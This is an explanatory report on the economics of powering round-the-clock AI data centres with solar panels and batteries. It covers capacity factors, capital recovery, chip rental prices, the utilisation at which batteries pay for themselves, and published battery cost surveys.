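# Solar capacity factor and the cost of batteries for round-the-clock computing

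## Capacity factor, round-the-clock loads and the units of cost

The capacity factor of a power plant is the energy it produces over a year divided by the energy it would produce if it ran at its rated power in every hour. For solar plants at good sites, it is about a quarter. Data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) draw nearly the same power day and night throughout the year, which their owners want because idle chips earn no money. An owner using solar power can cover the shortfall with extra panels and batteries, gas turbines or a grid connection. Some companies propose to avoid the shortfall by putting the computers in orbits where the sun almost never sets. Comparing these options requires a few units and ratios, several of which are easy to confuse.

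### Power, energy and the two prices of a battery

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A machine that draws one kilowatt (kW) for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady load of 1 MW uses 8,760 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. Dividing yearly energy by 8,760 hours gives average power. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) uses this method to convert the roughly 176 million MWh that US data centres used in 2023 into an average draw of 20.1 GW.

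A battery's power rating, in kW, is how fast it can charge or discharge, and its energy rating, in kWh, is how much it holds. Dividing the energy rating by the power rating gives its duration in hours. The standard battery in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) delivers 60 MW and stores 240 MWh, so it can run at full power for four hours. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the installed cost of four-hour batteries at about $140 per kWh. At that price, the 240 MWh battery costs $33.6 million, or $560 per kW.

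Confusing cost per kW with cost per kWh can lead to a large underestimate of what a battery will cost. Suppose a 100 MW data centre has to run on batteries through a 14-hour winter night. Multiplying 100 MW by $560 per kW gives $56 million, but that buys only four hours of storage. The whole night takes 1,400 MWh, which costs $196 million at $140 per kWh. The cost per kWh also varies with duration, because the cost of the cells scales with the energy stored, while the cost of the converters and transformers scales with the power. A long-duration battery therefore tends to cost less per kWh and more per kW than a short one.

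Quoted prices also vary widely by place and scope. In *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*, Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report an all-in cost of $458 per kWh for batteries that American developers built alongside solar plants in 2024. That is more than three times the figure from Dardour and colleagues for 2025, and the one-year price decline they report, close to 30%, explains only part of the difference.

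### What solar plants actually produce

A 100 MW solar plant running at full power all year would produce 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh. With a capacity factor of 25%, it produces a quarter of that, 219,000 MWh, which is an average of 25 MW. Its actual output varies from close to 100 MW at noon on a clear day to nothing at midnight.

The US Energy Information Administration's table *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels* lists an average capacity factor for large solar plants of 24.0% in 2025 and 23.2% in 2024. Nuclear plants reached 91.1% in 2025 and wind farms 33.8%. Seel and colleagues report that regional averages for solar range from 17% in the least sunny parts of the country to 31% in the sunniest, and that individual projects range from 7% to 37%.

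In cloudy Britain, solar's capacity factor was 11.1% in 2025 and 9.2% in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Renewable sources of energy* (2026). Those were the sunniest and least sunny years in a series that began in 2001. Weather alone can therefore change a country's solar output per panel by about a fifth from one year to the next.

Night and low sun account for most of the shortfall. On the equator at an equinox, the sun is up for half the day. With no air or cloud above it, a flat panel's output during daylight would follow the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon, which averages 2/π of its noon value, so the average over the full day would be half that, 1/π or 32%. A panel that turned to face the sun all day would average 50% under the same ideal conditions, the maximum possible without sunlight at night.

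Real plants recover some of the difference with trackers, which tilt the panels from east to west through the day. Seel and colleagues find that tracking adds about 5 percentage points to the median capacity factor, with larger gains in sunny regions, and 99% of the American capacity that opened in 2024 has it. Site quality matters more, as the median for the sunniest quarter of sites is 9 points above that for the least sunny quarter. This gap reflects both cloud and latitude. The share of new capacity with trackers rose from 53% to 95% between 2013 and 2023, but average capacity factors stagnated because developers were moving into cloudier states.

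An annual average hides seasonal variation. EIA records a capacity factor for the US solar fleet of 31.9% in June and July 2025 and 13.1% in December. If the 100 MW plant followed the national pattern, it would average 32 MW in midsummer and 13 MW in December, a gap that a battery carrying power from noon to midnight would not close.

A solar plant's capacity factor depends on whether its capacity is measured in direct current (DC), which the panels produce, or alternating current (AC), which the grid uses. An inverter converts DC to AC, and developers usually install more panel capacity than inverter capacity. The American figures above use the AC rating. Seel and colleagues report average 2024 costs of $1.61 per watt of AC and $1.22 per watt of DC, which imply about 1.3 watts of panels for each watt of inverter capacity. A plant that averages 25% of its AC rating therefore averages about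 19% of its DC rating, so 100 MW of panels would produce about 19 MW on average.

Modelled figures also run higher than measured ones. *Utility-Scale PV*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, sorts the country into ten classes of sunshine and estimates first-year capacity factors from 33.5% in the best down to 21.1% in the worst. Seel and colleagues compared plants' real output with simulations that used the actual weather at each site. Plants completed in 2022 produced a median of 93% of their simulated output in their first full year. Seel and colleagues suggest smoke, hail, hurricanes and inverter losses not captured by hourly models as possible causes.

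Output then declines as the plants age. Seel and colleagues measure a decline of 1.6% a year for whole projects, including the effects of failed inverters, stuck trackers and dirt, and perhaps some deliberate cutbacks that they could not remove from the data. Newkirk and colleagues, who model the panels alone, assume a loss of 1% in the first year and 0.55% a year afterwards. By the twentieth year, the first rate reduces a plant's output by more than a quarter, and the second by about 11%. This difference matters when deciding how much to build at a site with no grid to fall back on.

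### Capacity factor, utilisation and availability

The capacity factor describes the panels, while utilisation is the share of the year's hours in which the computers do useful work, or the share of their full output that they deliver. Availability describes the power supply between the panels and the computers. Newkirk and colleagues count a site as 99% available if its power system meets the full load of computing and cooling in at least 99% of hours, so the supply can fall short in up to about 88 hours a year. This test is strict, because an hour in which the supply covers 90% of the load still counts as a failure. Even with high availability, utilisation can be low if the chips have no work to do.

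The three can sit very far apart. A site whose panels have a capacity factor of 25% can run its computers at 99% utilisation, provided that it has enough panels and enough storage. Turyshev gives a formula that shows why it needs both. For a source that supplies an average load P, the required capacity is

$$P_{\text{required}} = P \times \max\left[\frac{1}{\chi\, CF},\ \frac{1}{\chi\, LF\, CC}\right]$$

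Here CF is the capacity factor. LF is the load factor, meaning the customer's average demand divided by its peak. CC is the capacity credit, the share of the source's rating that planners can count on when the system is under stress, and χ is the share of the power that can actually reach the customer. For panels on the site and a perfectly steady load, χ and LF are both 1. (British statisticians use "load factor" to mean capacity factor, a trap for anyone who compares sources.)

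The first term accounts for energy. A steady 100 MW load at a capacity factor of 25% needs at least 400 MW of solar capacity, before allowing for battery losses or bad weather. The second term, which accounts for timing, is finite only with storage. Panels alone have a capacity credit of zero at midnight, which makes the term infinite, so no number of them will serve the load.

Adding panels to keep the computers running lowers the panels' capacity factor. If the owner installs, for example, 600 MW of panels instead of 400 MW so that there is enough power on dull days, the panels can produce more on sunny days than the site can use or store. The computers use about 99 MW on average, which is only 16.5% of 600 MW. Official capacity factors exclude energy that a plant discards, so a well-run off-grid site could look like a poor solar plant in the statistics even though its computers hardly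 ever stop.

### Turning a purchase price into a yearly cost

Panels, batteries and chips all take most of their money at the start and repay it over different lives. The standard way to compare them is the capital recovery factor, the fraction of a purchase price that an asset must earn each year to repay that price with interest. For an interest rate r and a life of n years,

$$CRF = \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

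At 7%, the base rate Newkirk and colleagues use, the factor is 0.094 over 20 years and 0.244 over five. The table applies it to a million dollars of each kind of equipment. Batteries are given a life of 13 years because Newkirk and colleagues replace them then. The other two lives are round assumptions.

| Equipment | Life in years | Capital recovery factor at 7% | Needed each year per $1 million |
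|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 20 | 0.094 | $94,000 |
| Batteries | 13 | 0.120 | $120,000 |
| AI chips | 5 | 0.244 | $244,000 |

A dollar spent on chips thus has to earn about 2.6 times as much each year as a dollar spent on panels, regardless of how much a site spends on each. The difference comes almost entirely from the chips' shorter life, since interest alone would be $70,000 a year in all three rows.

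The levelised cost of electricity (LCOE) does the same job for a whole power system. It is the discounted lifetime cost divided by the discounted lifetime energy delivered:

$$LCOE = \frac{\sum_t C_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t E_t/(1+r)^t}$$

where C is the cost and E the energy in year t. Discounting the energy looks odd at first, since a megawatt-hour does not earn interest. But the sale of it brings in money, and the LCOE is the constant price at which that income exactly covers the costs. When yearly output and running costs stay level, the formula reduces to something one can do by hand: multiply the purchase price by the capital recovery factor, add the yearly running cost, and divide by the yearly energy.

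For the average American solar plant of 2024, at $1,610 per kW of AC capacity, the yearly capital charge over 20 years is $152. Seel and colleagues put operation and maintenance at about $11 per kW a year, not counting property tax, insurance and some other fees. At a 25% capacity factor, one kilowatt produces 2.19 MWh a year, so the electricity costs about $74 per MWh. Seel and colleagues calculate $60 without tax credits, using each project's own output and industry averages for lifetime and cost of capital. Much of a gap like this comes from the assumed lifetime. Over 30 years, the yearly charge falls to 8.1% of the capital cost, and the hand calculation gives $64. Worldwide, the average for new solar plants in 2025 was $44 per MWh, according to Dardour and colleagues.

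The cost per MWh is inversely proportional to the capacity factor. For the same plant over the same 20 years, the capital charge alone is $56 per MWh at a capacity factor of 31% and $102 at 17%.

The LCOE of a solar plant does not account for time of day. It counts a megawatt-hour at noon the same as one at midnight, which is reasonable for a plant that sells into a large grid with other sources. For computers that run all night on their own panels, the figure has to include the cost of the whole system, including batteries and surplus panels, divided by only the energy the computers receive.

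### The data centre as an electrical load

Training a large AI model can take months of continuous operation. Newkirk and colleagues report that demand is flat over hours and days, with each machine drawing on average 70 to 80% of its manufacturer's rated maximum. But over milliseconds, the power of a single machine can jump by thousands of watts, and because the machines work in step, these jumps happen at the same time. These swings can disturb other equipment on the same network.

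Fast swings in power demand are a problem of power quality, and small batteries and electronics close to the computers can absorb them. Newkirk and colleagues assume this in their main AC design, and they find that spreading a small share of the storage among the data halls changes the LCOE by 1% or less. The number of panels and the size of the main battery depend on the hourly load, which is well approximated as constant. The approximation is less accurate for inference, the work of answering users' queries, because that load can rise and fall with the number of people asking.

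Cooling adds to the computing load. Engineers express it through power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. The best sites come close to the theoretical limit of 1.0, mostly in cold climates where outside air provides much of the cooling, while hot and humid places need mechanical chillers. The cooling load does vary with the weather.

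Newkirk and colleagues model machines that each hold eight H100 accelerators (Nvidia chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI) and draw 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at most. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 such machines, so its computing load averages 91 MW and peaks at 106 MW. Cooling in near-worst weather and a 5% margin bring the design load to roughly 131 MW. The power equipment has to carry that design load, while the panels have to supply enough energy for the average computing load plus cooling.

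Without storage, such a site could compute only in daylight. Extra panels would help on dull mornings but not after sunset, so utilisation would stay below about half however many the owner bought, while the chips would still cost $244,000 a year for every million dollars spent on them. Batteries and surplus panels can power the missing hours, some far more cheaply than others. They are worth adding until the next hour of running costs more than it is worth to the owner of the chips.

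## What an idle accelerator costs

An owner who switches off a kilowatt of AI computers for an hour saves almost nothing, because the chips still age, interest still accrues on their purchase price, and solar panels burn no fuel. How much the owner should spend on panels and batteries depends on what an hour of lost computing costs.

### The cost of an hour of computing

Multiplying the price of the computers and the price of their power supply by the right capital recovery factors gives the yearly cost of each. Dividing the total by the hours of useful work gives the cost of running one kilowatt of computers for one hour:

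$$c = \frac{CRF_E\,E + CRF_P\,P}{8760\,u}$$

Here E is the price of the computers per kilowatt, P is the price of the power supply per kilowatt of computers, and u is the utilisation the power supply allows.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a comparison of data centres on Earth and in orbit, assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, replaced every five years. That makes E $25,600 per kilowatt. At 7% interest, each kilowatt of hardware costs $6,244 a year, or 71 cents an hour, whether or not it runs.

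Suppose the owner can choose between two solar supplies that each last 20 years. Firm solar, with enough panels and batteries to run the load at 97% utilisation, costs $8,125 per kilowatt of load. One kilowatt of panels without batteries costs $1,000 and runs the same computers at 25% utilisation.

| Per kilowatt of computers | Panels and batteries | Panels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, per year | $6,244 | $6,244 |
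| Power supply, per year | $767 | $94 |
| Utilisation | 97% | 25% |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour of computing | $0.83 | $2.89 |

Running only in daylight makes each hour of computing about 3.5 times as expensive, even though the power supply costs only an eighth as much. A daylight-only site would need 3.9 kilowatts of computers to match the output of one kilowatt on firm solar. Those would cost about $99,000, while the batteries and extra panels that make them unnecessary cost $7,125.

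The result depends little on the price of the power supply. Doubling the price of panels and batteries would raise the cost of computing on firm solar by only 11%. Even if a daylight site got free power for half the hours of the year, which is more than panels without storage can supply, computing there would still cost $1.43 per kilowatt-hour.

Computers have also become more expensive than Forethought assumed. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, checked this against the accounts of IREN, a company that builds data centres and rents out the computing. For a 200 MW project, IREN bought $5.8 billion of servers, or $29,000 per kilowatt. The data centre itself costs another $14,000 to $16,000 per kilowatt. Bank of America estimates the total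 at $49,000 per kilowatt, and at about $57,000 for sites that focus on AI.

The building sits idle whenever the chips do, so its cost counts too. With $29,000 of computers and a $15,000 building that lasts 20 years, an hour of computing costs $1.09 on firm solar and $3.92 when the computers run only in daylight, or 3.6 times as much. More expensive equipment cannot raise this ratio above 3.9, because the computers run 97% of the time on firm solar and 25% of the time on daylight alone.

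Interest rates matter even less. IREN pays about 7% on debt backed by a Microsoft contract and 9% on debt for customers with weaker credit. At 9%, the ratio using Forethought's hardware price is still about 3.5.

### The equipment price at which batteries stop paying

For cheap enough equipment, the answer reverses. Let A be the yearly cost of the equipment per kilowatt. Daylight running and firm solar cost the same per hour of use when

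$$\frac{A + 767}{0.97} = \frac{A + 94}{0.25}$$

Solving gives A = $139 a year, which is equivalent to a purchase price of about $570 per kilowatt over five years at 7%. AI computers cost 45 times as much per kilowatt.

Looking only at the extra hours gives the same answer. Moving from panels alone to firm solar adds $673 a year to the power bill and about 6,300 running hours, so each extra hour costs 10.7 cents. For equipment at $570 per kilowatt, an hour of running in daylight also costs 10.7 cents. If the equipment is cheaper than that, the owner would do better to buy a second machine and run both by day.

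| Equipment price per kW | Cost per kWh of use, panels and batteries | Cost per kWh of use, panels alone | Panels alone ÷ panels and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.09 | $0.05 | 0.6 |
| $570 | $0.11 | $0.11 | 1.0 |
| $2,000 | $0.15 | $0.27 | 1.8 |
| $5,000 | $0.23 | $0.60 | 2.6 |
| $25,600 | $0.83 | $2.89 | 3.5 |

Few machines cost less than $570 per kilowatt. Electric water heaters do, because they are little more than a heating element in a tank, and so do some simple pumps. Their owners can also store the hot or pumped water, which is much cheaper than storing electricity. The threshold is higher for longer-lived machines, because their owners have more years to recover the price. For a machine that lasts 20 years, it is about $1,470 per kilowatt.

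An owner can also choose a utilisation between these two. In November 2024, Casey Handmer, the founder of the solar fuel company Terraform Industries, published a simulation on his blog that finds the best utilisation for loads of different capital cost. The best utilisation was about 0.98 for a load that costs $50,000 per kilowatt, the figure Huang would give for AI infrastructure two years later, and lower for cheaper loads. *How much does it cost to back up solar with batteries?*, a Roots of Progress blog post, summarises the lower end of Handmer's results, where equipment that costs less than about $1 per watt, or $1,000 per kilowatt, should have few or no batteries and run for part of the day. Terraform is designing its methane plants to work this way. Handmer's threshold falls between the $570 for a five-year life and the $1,470 for a 20-year life. The match is rough because he looked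 for the best mix, while the calculation above compares only two.

The best utilisation is the point at which the average cost of computing stops falling. If S(u) is the yearly cost of a power supply that allows utilisation u, the owner should keep adding panels and batteries until

$$\frac{dS}{du} = \frac{A + S(u)}{u}$$

The left side is the marginal cost of utilisation, and the right side is its average cost. For Forethought's computers at 97% utilisation, the right side is $7,227 a year, or $72 for each percentage point. That would justify spending $766 on extra panels and batteries, almost a tenth of the cost of the whole power supply, to gain one percentage point, or 88 more hours of work a year. For a machine that costs $1,000 per kilowatt, the same improvement would justify spending only $110.

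Even for expensive chips, the most economical uptime is below 100%, because the last hours to cover fall in the worst weather and need the most solar panels and batteries per hour gained. Slowing the chips on those days instead of stopping them avoids part of the loss.

### What the rental market pays for an hour

The formula gives the cost of computing, but an owner deciding whether to pay for another hour also needs to know what the hour would earn. Newkirk and colleagues estimate this from the rental market, using an index price of $2.40 an hour for an H100. They reason that an owner who gets less than this from a chip should rent it to someone else, so an hour is worth at least the rent. A company training its own frontier models may value its chips at much more.

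The design load of 131 MW for 100,000 accelerators is 1.31 kW each, including cooling. At $2.40 per accelerator-hour, the computing is worth about $1.83 per kilowatt-hour. The value of each kilowatt-hour used is somewhat higher, because the average draw is below the design load. Newkirk and colleagues use grid prices of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston and 18.5 cents in south-eastern California, so the computing is worth about 33 times the price of electricity in Houston and 10 times the price in south-eastern California.

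The rent is also more than twice the $0.83 that an hour of computing costs on firm solar. That is roughly as expected, because the rent also covers the building, the network, the staff and the hours when no customer wants the chip.

Rents have risen since that index price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual transactions averaged $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Newer chips rent for more but also draw more power. According to Dborin's *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 accelerators draws about 143 kW, or 2 kW per chip, and each chip rents for around $6 an hour. For the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives three current index prices between $6.62 and $8.92.

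Longer contracts bring in less per megawatt of computing. Cape Fear Advisors found yearly prices per megawatt of about $40 million for commitments of three to six months, more than $20 million for three years, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five years. Dividing these by 8,760 hours and 1,000 kilowatts gives prices per kilowatt-hour without assuming how much power a chip draws.

| Rental price | As quoted | Per kilowatt-hour |
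|---|---|---|
| H100, index price in Newkirk and colleagues | $2.40 per GPU-hour | $1.83 |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 per GPU-hour | $2.09 |
| H100, median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 per GPU-hour | $2.69 |
| GB300, 2026 | about $6 per GPU-hour | about $3.00 |
| B200, December 2026, at 2 kW per chip | $6.62 to $8.92 per GPU-hour | $3.30 to $4.50 |
| Five-year contracts | $9.7 million to $18.7 million per MW a year | $1.11 to $2.13 |
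| Contracts of three to six months | about $40 million per MW a year | about $4.60 |

Most of the contract prices are based only on the power of the computing equipment, not of the whole site. IREN's sites need 1.6 megawatts in total for each megawatt of computing, and counting all of that power would reduce the lowest contract price from $1.11 to about 70 cents. CoreWeave does not disclose which measure it uses for its $40 million figure.

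Microsoft pays IREN the lowest price, $9.7 million per megawatt per year, which leaves IREN little margin to cover idle hours. Over five years Microsoft will pay about $48 million per megawatt. By IREN's own figures, the chips and the data centre cost $43 million to $45 million per megawatt before power, staff and interest.

The value of reliability can also be calculated from the rent. Raising availability from 90% to 99% adds nine hours of computing in every hundred. At $2.40 an hour, that is worth about 22 cents per accelerator for every hour of the year. An accelerator and its cooling draw roughly a kilowatt on average, so this agrees with Newkirk and colleagues' estimate of about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour of power delivered. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one hour in a hundred, so it is worth only about 2 cents. Newkirk and colleagues find that the step to 99% pays for itself in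 every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's, but that the step to 99.9% is not worth its cost in any of them if only the value of computing is counted.

### When an idle chip costs less

All of this assumes that chips are expensive and have plenty of paying work, but rents have already fallen sharply once. The composite price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025, according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Demand then recovered. On-demand H100s sold out in February 2026, and contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes chips as very hard to find in those months.

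Reports from late 2026 disagree on whether chip rental prices are falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has handed back chips and that SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Сизов quotes index publishers who saw only a small, one-off dip after new American limits on remote access to chips. Their B200 prices were higher than three months earlier. Both accounts could be right, since SpaceX's reduced rent is still above all three B200 indexes.

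The falling price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, is a better reason to expect lower rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) finds that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices collapsed. Customers used more tokens, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. Companies that rent chips to produce tokens cannot keep paying more for chips while earning less per token, unless each chip produces many more tokens.

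But rents would have to fall very far to change the decision about batteries. Each extra hour that firm solar provides costs 10.7 cents per kilowatt, or about 14 cents for an H100. The October transaction price was almost 20 times that. If rents fell, the last few percent of hours would be the first to stop being worth supplying, because they cost far more than the average.

The same 14 cents applies to old chips. If an H100 still rents for $2.74 an hour, leaving it idle costs its owner $2.74 an hour, regardless of what the owner paid for it or whether an accountant has written it down to zero. Some old chips keep their value. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave renewed a contract for A100s, the generation before the H100, for three years on terms close to those of a typical one-year deal. But if nobody would rent or buy a working chip, the equipment price is zero. An hour of computing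 then costs about 4 cents in daylight and 9 cents on firm solar, so the owner should run the chip by day.

Chips may also lack work. Brokers suspect that some AI developers committed to more servers than they can use, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculates that a GB300 running open models could typically earn three to ten times its rent from tokens. But this requires steady demand for every token all year, and Dborin writes that the bottleneck is selling tokens rather than generating them. An owner without enough customers may therefore lose no money by leaving chips idle at night.

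Even if all the work could wait for the sun, firm solar at its full price would give cheaper computing than running only in daylight, as long as the chips had work for more than 28% of their full output. An owner who expected to fill only half the hours would also buy fewer batteries, which lowers the threshold further. Work that users want immediately cannot wait for daylight.

The Roots of Progress points out that a data centre doing offline work such as training does not need very high availability. Training can therefore run at a site powered only during daylight, but this does not make the site cheap, because the owner still pays for the chips while they sit idle overnight.

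Running chips less might make them last longer. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, and uses a failure rate of roughly 9% a year. If every failure came from use and the owner replaced each failed chip at full price, savings on replacements would cut the cost of computing at a daylight site from 3.5 to 2.9 times the cost on firm solar. In the extreme case, where chips wear out only through use and never become obsolete, computers that last five years on firm solar would last almost 20 running only in daylight. Their computing would still cost about 1.4 times as much, because the owner pays interest on idle chips for longer.

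Chips become obsolete, which counts against leaving them idle. An hour on an H100 rented for more than twice as much in late 2023 as in late 2025. Сизов reports an estimate by Ornn, one of the index publishers, that renting out a B200 recovers its purchase price in about nine months at current rents. At a quarter of the hours, that would take three years, even if rents held steady. Daily shutdowns would also repeatedly heat and cool the chips, and Forethought lists temperature cycling among the causes of failure on Earth.

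A shortage of power changes the calculation more than any of this. Сизов mentions fears that in the coming years manufacturers will deliver more chips than data centres can install and run. An owner with spare chips and a limited budget for power should count only the cost of the power. On firm solar, $8,125 supplies an average of 0.97 kW of computing. The same sum buys about 8.1 kW of panels without batteries, which supply an average of 2 kW, so the daylight site would do about twice as much computing.

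It would also tie up eight times as many chips, worth about $208,000 at Forethought's price. That makes sense only if the owner cannot sell the chips to anyone with spare power, and at the B200 rents of late 2026 there should be plenty of buyers. A general shortage of power would also raise the rent of chips that already have power, which would make every extra hour that a battery provides more valuable. The shortage would also favour whichever power supply is ready first, because an hour of computing lost while waiting for construction costs as much as an hour lost to darkness.

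## Panels and batteries for a steady kilowatt

The firm solar supply that costs $8,125 per kilowatt has 6 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries for each kilowatt of load. Those quantities come from Ember, an energy think tank that modelled solar power with batteries in 12 cities. A rough calculation for an average day gives similar quantities.

### Sizing for an average day

A steady load of 1 kW uses 24 kWh a day. At a capacity factor of 20%, each kilowatt of panels produces 4.8 kWh a day, so 5 kW of panels would be enough if the battery lost no energy. Real batteries lose some, and the loss depends on how much of the day's energy passes through them.

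Suppose the sun is up for 12 hours and the panels' output follows a sine curve. The panels then produce less than 1 kW for roughly the first and last 70 minutes of daylight, and nothing at night. They serve about 10.8 kWh of the load directly, and the battery has to deliver the other 13.2 kWh. If the battery returns 90% of the energy that goes into it, delivering 13.2 kWh takes 14.7 kWh of charging. The panels therefore have to produce 25.5 kWh a day. In general,

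$$P_{\text{panels}} = \frac{E_{\text{direct}} + E_{\text{battery}}/\eta}{24\,CF}$$

where E is the energy in kWh that reaches the load by each route and η is the battery's round-trip efficiency. At a capacity factor of 20%, this gives 5.3 kW of panels, and at 21.2% it gives exactly 5 kW. At 16%, which Dardour and colleagues report as the world average for new solar plants in 2025, the load needs 6.6 kW. In Britain's sunniest recent year, at 11.1%, it would have needed 9.6 kW.

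These are DC ratings. They agree with the first section's figure of 4 kW of AC capacity per kilowatt of load, because 4 kW of AC capacity corresponds to about 5.2 kW of panels in DC terms.

The battery has to last through the longest nights, which are about 15 hours in the middle latitudes. On a clear winter day, with enough panels to meet the whole day's needs, the battery would also have to supply part of the load for about 40 minutes after sunrise and again before sunset. It would deliver about 15.6 kWh in all. Roughly half of the 10% loss occurs during discharge, so the battery would have to hold about 16.5 kWh.

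Ember's figure of 17 kWh is close to this, but Ember explains it differently. It adds two hours of storage to a 15-hour night because operators avoid completely filling and emptying batteries, to make them last longer. Manufacturers often build in this margin, and Ember reports that they typically install at least 10% more cells than the usable capacity they sell. A battery sold as 17 kWh of usable storage may therefore contain nearly 19 kWh of cells, so buyers can't directly compare a price per usable kWh with a price per kWh of cells.

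This battery also charges and discharges slowly. The load never takes more than 1 kW, and the panels' surplus peaks at about 2.3 kW on the average day above. A 17 kWh battery that charges at 2.3 kW has a duration of about seven hours. Ember finds that battery equipment gets only slightly cheaper per kWh beyond four hours, the duration most price surveys cover.

### Ember's twelve cities

In Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), 5 kW of fixed panels and 17 kWh of batteries supply a constant 1 kW on an average day in Las Vegas. Many days are worse than average, so Ember's full-year model uses more panels but the same proportion of batteries, with 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries for a 1 GW load. Ember simulated this system hour by hour in each city, using weather from 2005 to 2023.

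| City | Share of hours with the full 1 GW | Hours a year that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 99% | 88 |
| Las Vegas | 97% | 263 |
| Johannesburg | 95% | 438 |
| Abuja | 92% | 701 |
| Madrid | 88% | 1,051 |
| Birmingham, UK | 62% | 3,329 |

The figures for Johannesburg, Abuja and Madrid come from Energy Central's *Solar + Storage Can Power the World Day and Night*. Mexico City also reaches at least 95%.

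Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run 'close to 24/365'* (2025), written by the study's researchers, defines the percentage as the share of hours in which the system delivers at least 1 GW. The system may still deliver part of the load in the other hours, so the share of energy served should be at least as high. Treating 97% as the computers' utilisation is therefore slightly cautious if they can run at reduced power.

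In Madrid, most of the missing hours fall on short, cloudy days from November to January, while in Hyderabad they fall during the summer monsoon. Even on Muscat's cloudiest day, the system runs the full load for 18 hours. Ember's researchers conclude that clouds are a greater obstacle than night, since a battery of this size already covers the night.

Ember puts the cost for Las Vegas at $104 per MWh, down from $132 a year earlier. Solar power without storage would cost $41 per MWh there, which allows a rough split of the $104. If 5 kW of panels is just enough on an average day, 6 kW produces about 11.1 MWh a year, at a cost of about $457. The load receives only 8.5 MWh of that, so the panels account for about $54 of the cost of each megawatt-hour delivered, and the battery and everything else for about $50. Around 19% of the panels' output is wasted on sunny days, and another 5% is lost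 in the battery.

The $104 figure combines Las Vegas weather with world average prices for equipment and borrowing. A developer in Nevada would pay American prices, which are much higher. The study's battery price of $165 per kWh also left out installation and grid connection, according to TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember*. However, battery prices fell steeply in the following months.

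For many users, Ember's researchers recommend a smaller system that supplies constant power 60 to 90% of the time, with another source for the rest. They suggest that 99.7% might suit an off-grid data centre, where reliability matters more than cheap power.

Developers have started to build on this scale. At Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates, the state-owned company Masdar is developing 5.2 GW of solar and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW. This mix has fewer panels and more storage than Ember's model, and would cost $7,575 per kilowatt of load at the prices in the worked example below, about 7% less than Ember's. On a smaller scale, a Saudi resort development of 16 hotels, completed in 2023, runs entirely on solar power.

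### What a battery costs

A quoted battery price may cover only the cells, a pack of cells with its electronics, a turnkey system (all the equipment, ready to install), or a working installation. Confusing these can easily double or halve an estimate.

| What the price covers | Place and date | Dollars per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Cells for storage | China, November 2025 | 40 |
| Packs for storage | World, 2025 | 70 |
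| Packs for storage | World, 2026 | 89 |
| Turnkey system | World, 2024 | 165 |
| Turnkey system | World, 2025 | 117 |
| Turnkey system | China, 2025 | 73 |
| Turnkey system | Europe, 2025 | 177 |
| Turnkey system | United States, 2025 | 219 |
| Installed project, four hours or more | Outside China and the US, October 2025 | 125 |
| Installed project, four hours | World, 2025 | 140 |

The turnkey prices come from surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF, which Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) summarises. The 2025 survey drew on 596 submissions and found that four-hour systems cost $110 per kWh and two-hour systems $124. BloombergNEF attributes much of the decline to larger cells and denser containers. Systems with cells of 300 amp-hours or more cost half as much as those with smaller cells. Overcapacity also lowered prices, as Chinese suppliers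 with too few buyers at home sold cheaply in Europe, where prices fell 37% in a year.

Ember's estimate of $125 per kWh covers a complete project. About $75 is for equipment from China, nearly 90% of it for the containers of cells, and the other $50 is for installation and grid connection. The 2024 figure of $165 covers only equipment, so comparing it with $125 understates the fall in prices.

Tenders from 2025 support the estimate. Equipment for two Saudi projects of 2.45 GWh each, at Tabuk and Hail, cost $73 to $75 per kWh, and engineering and construction cost another $47 to $48. An Italian auction in October closed at €13 per kWh of capacity a year over 15 years. Specialists interviewed by Ember think this corresponds to a project cost of about $120 per kWh. An Indian auction cleared lower, at about $12 per kWh a year, but the Indian government also pays developers a subsidy of just over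 $20 per kWh.

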